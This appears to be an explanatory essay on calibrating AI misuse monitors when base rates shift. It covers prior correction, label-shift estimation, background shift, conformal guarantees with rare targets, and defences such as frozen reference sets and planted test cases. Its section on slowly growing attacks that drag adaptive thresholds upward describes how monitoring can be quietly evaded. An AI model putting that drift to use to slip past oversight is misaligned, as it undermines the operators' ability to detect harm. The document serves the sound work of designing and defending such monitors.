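Some monitors give each case a probability of being harmful, and that probability should change when the base rate does. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction. With two classes, it is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a case is a target divided by the chance that it isn't:

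new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If harm becomes thirteen times as common, a request that used to have a 7% chance of being harmful now has about a 50% chance. An operator who wants to flag everything above 50% should lower the threshold on the original score. A CFAR detector would leave the threshold where it was, and a monitor that flags a fixed number of requests would raise it.

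The correction needs the new base rate, which the operator usually has to estimate. Saerens and colleagues do so from the probabilities themselves:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct the probability of every new case to the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and use the average as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

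They tested this on an artificial dataset, training a neural network on equal numbers of two classes and then changing the proportions. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, the method estimated its share at 14.7%. Estimating it from the network's yes-or-no decisions and known error rates gave 18.1%. Correcting the probabilities with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true share. But 10% was the lowest share tested in this experiment, and it is a thousand times the base rate in the worked example. The result therefore gives little reason to trust the method on rare misuse.

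Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, returned to estimating class proportions from a classifier's decisions, a method that was already standard when Saerens and colleagues wrote, and tested it on image classifiers. The operator uses labelled data to measure how often each true class receives each output, then solves a set of linear equations to find the class proportions that would produce the current outputs. With two classes, the solution is the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

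Their motivating example is a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It flags 0.1% of patients in its first months and 5% in January. Suppose it catches 70% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.03% of other patients. The formula then gives a base rate of 0.1% for the early months and 7.1% for January, so more patients have pneumonia in January than the classifier flags.

Lipton and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true proportions as the data grows, but the errors are large when the classifier barely separates the classes. Estimates for rare classes can be negative, and Lipton and colleagues set these to zero before retraining a classifier. If the base rate keeps changing, the operator also has to choose how much recent traffic to use, which involves the same trade-off as a rolling threshold.

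### When the background has moved as well

All these methods assume that only the proportions of harmful and harmless cases have changed, and that the scores within each group are distributed as before. If the hospital had bought a new X-ray machine in January and its images had raised the false alarm rate to 4.9%, the classifier would also have flagged 5% of patients, even without an outbreak.

AI monitors can produce this kind of false outbreak. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of its monitors to flag 1% of ordinary prompts from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of ordinary prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. An operator who moved from the first population to the second and assumed that *f* was still 1% and *d* was 90% would conclude that 1.1% to 2.9% of the new prompts were harmful, even if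 none were.

The error rates may also change with the population being measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an evaluator can reuse a judge's measured error rates on another model only if those rates are the same for both models. In malware detection, Barbero and colleagues write that it can be extremely hard to tell how much of a classifier's error comes from each kind of shift.

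As a partial check, Lipton and colleagues suggest combining the old labelled cases in the newly estimated proportions and comparing the mixture with the new data. If only the base rate has changed, the two should match.

For the doubled flags, the check would measure how far the scores lie above the threshold. If harmless and harmful scores each follow an exponential distribution, like the radar echoes of rain and aircraft, about 82 requests per million score more than twice the threshold before the change. That number rises to about 85 if the background has risen slightly, or to about 1,060 if harmful requests have risen thirteenfold. Real scores won't follow this model exactly, but a cluster of new flags just above the threshold is a sign of background shift. The check fails if a new kind of harmless request scores as high as an attack, so it can't replace reviewing flags.

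A more flexible method allows the mix within each class to change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* divides the classes into subclasses and assumes that only the subclass proportions vary. For Gemini's cyber probe, harmless security questions and ordinary requests would be separate subclasses, because the probe flags them at very different rates. An increase in security questions would no longer look like an increase in attacks. The method still can't account for a kind of request that was absent when the operator measured the error rates.

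### Too few confirmed targets

Correcting for a new base rate can also make decisions less safe. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied a system that either clears a patient without human review or sends the case to a person. They used records of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom had died within two years. The risk model came from another group, in which such deaths were more common.

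After correcting the model's probabilities for the lower death rate, the researchers set one conformal threshold for all patients, designed to rule out a patient's true outcome no more than 10% of the time. The correction reduced the share of patients sent to review from 100% to 42.5%, but the system then cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. Overall coverage, the share of patients whose true outcome the system did not rule out, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%.

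The 10% error limit applies to all patients together, and 22.8% of them died, so the system could miss up to 44% of the deaths and stay within the limit. When targets are rarer than the permitted error rate, the system could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee.

Setting a separate threshold for deaths avoids this, but a 90% guarantee then needs at least nine deaths in the calibration data. Li and colleagues repeatedly split the patients at random, using 31 for calibration, and 77% of those samples contained eight deaths or fewer, too few for the method to clear anyone. Averaged over all the splits, the method sent 95.6% of patients to review and cleared 1.7% of those who died. With 61 patients for calibration, nearly every sample had enough deaths, but 85% of patients still went to review and only 31 remained to test the result.

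A second risk model, based on scans, behaved almost identically with and without the correction, so correcting the base rate doesn't always cause this problem. The exact percentages are uncertain because one group of patients had only 28 deaths. The shortage of confirmed targets would be far worse for an AI monitor. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 90,000 random requests to find nine harmful ones. Guaranteeing that a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests requires 99 harmful examples, or about a million labelled requests.

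### Attacks that become part of the background

The operator may not notice a slow enough increase. Suppose harmful requests start at 100 per million and grow by 1% a day. The monitor's flag count initially rises by about one a day, while chance moves it up or down by about 33. After 300 days, harmful requests are about twenty times as common. With the original threshold, the monitor would now raise about 2,780 flags per million, up from 1,090. If the operator has kept resetting the threshold to produce 1,090 flags, the count will not show the increase, and the monitor can catch at most 55% of the harmful requests.

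A conformal threshold has the same weakness if attacks enter its reference data. If 0.1% of reference scores exceed the threshold and harmful requests make up 0.2% of the reference data, at most half of those requests can score above it, and if they make up 1%, at most a tenth can. Axelsson listed this as a weakness of anomaly detectors, since an attacker might train the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

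Removing every flagged case from the reference data makes the next threshold too low, because most flags are false alarms and removing them cuts off the top of the harmless distribution. If the operator recalculates the threshold each month from that month's data, with a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, the actual rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points each time and reach about 1% after nine months. The operator should remove only the flags that reviewers have confirmed as attacks, which means paying for the reviews.

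### Defences and what they cost

A company can keep a frozen reference set beside the one it updates and calculate a threshold from each. In the example of slow growth, the frozen threshold would produce two and a half times as many flags as the adaptive one after 300 days. The company couldn't tell from the gap alone whether attacks or new harmless uses had caused it, so someone would still have to review the extra flags. The frozen set also becomes less relevant each month, and the company has to rescore all of it after a model update.

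Limiting how fast the threshold can move prevents a sudden wave of attacks from raising it before anyone has looked, but it also slows the response to harmless change. If the adaptive threshold may cut the flag rate by no more than 10% a week, a background shift that raises false alarms tenfold takes 22 weeks to correct. A speed limit also doesn't stop attacks that grow by 1% a day from gradually raising the threshold. To prevent that, the company needs to limit how far the threshold can move from the frozen one without a person's approval.

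Reviewers can check a sample of flagged requests to see which flags are correct, but missed attacks are among the unflagged requests, which are far more numerous. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged requests are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of them and find no harmful ones. At 80 a day, that would take more than a year.

Dobi and colleagues reduce the work by sampling items with high risk scores more often and giving those items less weight. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so the estimate doesn't depend on the enforcement threshold. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring requests and 1,000 of the other 990,000. Each harmful request in the first sample counts as ten, and each one in the second counts as 990. The method is efficient if most attacks score near the top. Otherwise, a single harmful request found among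 the low scores can change the estimate greatly.

Reviewing the cases a classifier is least certain about is a poor substitute for random sampling. In Herzog and colleagues' tests of malware classifiers, the 400 most uncertain apps each month contained between 17% and 31% of the errors, while random selection would have found about 12%. The classifiers made the other 69% to 83% of their errors with more confidence.

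Sending planted test cases through the live system measures *d* directly. With 200 cases and a true detection probability of 90%, the estimate will typically be within about 2 percentage points of the true value. Without a measurement of *d*, an absence of flags means little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model checking transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the defects, and in one setting it flagged none. No formula can recover the true rate from a count of zero. If a checker that weak reports defects in 10% of cases, the paper's rough calculation puts the true rate between 29% and 56%.

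Planted cases should include requests that are hard to detect. A monitor that has lost most of its sensitivity may still catch the easy ones, just as a radar in that condition can still show a strong test signal. Recording the planted cases' scores as well as the alarms would show a decline before the monitor starts to miss them. Planted cases also have to be kept out of the reference data and the flag count. If a company planted 200 in a million requests, they would outnumber the 100 real harmful requests and raise the flag count by about 17%.

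The main drawback of planted attacks is that the company must keep writing new ones, especially as developers may tune the monitor to those they know about. Planted attacks also don't measure *f*, but the company can check for changes in it by rerunning a fixed set of harmless requests. If the flag rate on that set changes, the monitor or the model it reads has changed. If that rate stays the same while live flags double, the traffic has changed, and reviewing 50 of the live flags will show whether the new requests are harmful.
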